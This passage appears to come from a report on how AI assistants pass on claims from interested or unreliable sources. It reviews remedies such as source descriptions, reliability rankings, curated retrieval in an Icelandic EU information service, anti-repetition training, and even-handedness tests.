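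Part of this success may depend on fact-checkers' work. Abu-Fadel also describes research in which models rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of those that none had. Fact-checkers are unlikely to rebut the 4,000 jobs figure, since it is correct. None of these 2026 experiments repeats the SMeL test's summary task, so they don't show how much better current models are at keeping an unreliable source out of a summary.

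### Describing the source to the model

One remedy is to give the model a description of each source along with its text. For the *Shift Ledger*, the description could be "funded by a restaurant owners' association."

The evidence suggests that models would use the description, but not always sensibly. Khan and colleagues replaced sources' names with credentials and found that models consistently favoured journals with a higher citation index. They were less consistent about news outlets. Some models preferred outlets with more followers and others preferred those with fewer, and the effect of an outlet's age depended on whether the description gave its age or its founding year. None of the descriptions in these experiments included a source's funding, so how models would use that is unknown.

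Song and colleagues found that models relied more on a site's name when information about the item itself was missing. Supplying that information reduced the effect. In Ruth's case, the information would be the usual winter job losses. Somebody would have to collect and update it, and a wrong description could make every answer that used it misleading.

A developer could also rank pages by reliability before the model sees them. *AuthorityBench* (2026) describes earlier systems that give less weight to sources that have low scores or conflict with others. But a fixed score can't reflect that a source may be reliable on one subject and not on another. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* gives the example of how often people can take ibuprofen, where a doctor may be as good a source as a city health commission but rank below it. The restaurant owners may be an excellent source on what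 a kitchen costs to run but a poor one on what caused the job losses.

### Approved sites

An assistant can also work from a list of approved sites. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of this. It evaluated a service at the University of Iceland that answers questions about the European Union. Iceland had scheduled a referendum for August 2026 on whether to resume membership talks.

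The service used Google's Gemini models in two ways. One version searched the open web, with instructions to prefer a list of trusted sites and avoid partisan ones. The other was limited to about 670 articles that experts had written for the service, mostly between 2011 and 2013. Five students with knowledge of European affairs reviewed the answers.

Reviewers objected to at least one source in 35% of the web answers, usually because they considered it untrustworthy. Their most common complaints were that a page came from a partisan outlet or was an opinion piece. Most of these objections were one reviewer's judgement, so another group might have reached a different figure. Answers with a doubtful source read about as well as the others, so a reader couldn't have spotted the problem from the writing.

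The list of trusted sites had little effect. Including it in the instructions raised the share of citations to those sites from 12% to 21%, so almost four in five still went elsewhere. Other details of the setup may matter more. In the web answers written for the review, the assistant never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster. In the test of the list, which used a different citation format and took place a few days apart, it cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without.

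Restricting the model to the approved articles was much more effective, but it had a high cost. Reviewers judged that this version answered the question 48.5% of the time, compared with 91.5% for web search. Of the answers that did address the question, they considered 87% from the approved articles publishable with minor edits, and 72% from the web. Multiplying these gives the share that were both responsive and publishable:

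Approved articles: 0.485 × 0.87 = 42%

Web search: 0.915 × 0.72 = 66%

When the approved articles didn't cover a question, the assistant usually said so. For a public service, that may be better than answering from a doubtful page. But a fixed collection would probably contain nothing on Ruth's question, which concerns a law only a few months old.

Lists of sites also miss differences within a site. The reviewers marked several pages from Vísir, a mainstream Icelandic news portal, as untrustworthy, all of them opinion pieces by outside contributors. An op-ed by the head of the restaurant owners' association would also get through if it appeared in an approved newspaper. Blocklists miss copies of blocked material on other sites, as they do in training text.

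### Training and second checks

Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, to resist repetition. The training kept its answers to prompts with a repeated table close to its original answers without the repetition. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%, while the model kept at least 72.5% of its original preference between sources.

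That is a large improvement, but it came in a multiple-choice test with fictional facts. The training also preserves whatever preferences the model started with. Favouring a government registry over a social media user makes sense for a birth date, but the same preference would make laundering worse when the government is the partisan source, as with Chinese state media.

There is less evidence on training models to say who makes a contested claim. Schuster and colleagues mention earlier work in which researchers taught models to give each possible answer with its source when documents conflict. That comes close to what Ruth needs, but her documents may not conflict, and the source worth naming may be the page's funder instead of its publisher. Training on such cases would need examples in which someone had already traced the interest behind the claim. This training could also lengthen answers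 with names that readers don't need, such as a source for the boiling point of water.

Asking the assistant to check its evidence again would take less effort. Schuster and colleagues told models to assess the sources behind each answer and not be influenced by repetition. This helped, but in most cases it didn't fully restore the original preferences. Song and colleagues reduced the effect of a site's name by telling models to counter preconceptions about it, but Khan and colleagues' instructions mostly failed. The studies used different instructions and tasks, so their results don't show which wording would work for news.

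Einarsson and colleagues suggest having a separate model check each cited page against written criteria. They haven't tested this, and it would add a second round of processing to every question. A separate checker might avoid Gemini's mistake of labeling a source unreliable and then using it anyway. But for Ruth's question, it would have to check more than the cited page.

### Who decides what is reliable

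As with labels, people will suspect whoever writes the list, the scores or the checker's criteria of favouring one side. In Iceland, the outlets that reviewers objected to most had audiences that leaned right and nationalist, so a blocklist based on those objections would remove more of what opponents of the EU read. The reviewers were told to judge editorial standards, not political positions, and in a national survey the public also rated these outlets among the least independent. Even so, Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that people could see their reviewers as pro-EU. Iceland's foreign ministry also funds the service, although it had no part in the evaluation.

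Official institutions aren't a neutral standard either. Schuster and colleagues note that interest groups can capture institutions, and that accounts from people with little power are sometimes more credible than the official one. Wan and colleagues add that users may not want a model to choose whom they should trust. Einarsson and colleagues suggest letting users choose which kinds of sites an assistant may search, but someone could use that setting to see only their own side.

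Naming a source's interest avoids part of this dispute. An assistant could tell Ruth who pays for the *Shift Ledger*, which is a matter of fact, and leave her to judge whether it is reliable. It would have to do this consistently, because disclosing when employers fund a site but not when unions do would be biased even if every disclosure were true.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers publish principles for how their models should handle politics. OpenAI's Model Spec has one called "Seek the truth together", under which models should help users make their own decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. Most of the Spec consists of guidelines that users and developers can override.

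Anthropic describes similar aims for Claude. Since early 2024 it has trained its models to discuss politics objectively and to avoid strong partisan positions on complex issues where reasonable people disagree. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company released a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it directly in training. Anthropic cautions that Claude's behaviour might not always live up to it.

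These principles concern the assistant's own stance, so an assistant could follow them and still pass on a lobby's claim without naming the lobby. To cover Ruth's case, a rule would have to require the assistant to say who makes a disputed claim and what stake they have in it.

Developers also measure even-handedness. In November 2025, as the Trump administration campaigned against "woke AI", Anthropic described its efforts to make Claude treat competing viewpoints with equal depth, according to Fortune (2025). It also released a test of even-handedness. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* gives scores of 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. TokenFeed reports 95% and 96% for Claude models in 2026.

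Anthropic designed the test, but a competitor ranked first, so the company is less likely to have tailored it to favor its own models. Forum AI's outside audit found a left lean in Claude's biased answers, so a high score on one measure doesn't prove that a model is unbiased. The Decoder saw the training as a concession to political demands in the United States.

A test of even-handedness also can't detect laundering that affects both sides equally. Suppose Ruth's answer gave equal space to the restaurant owners' figure for lost jobs and a union's figure for higher pay, but named neither group. The answer could score very well, even though Ruth couldn't tell from it that both figures came from groups with a stake in the law.
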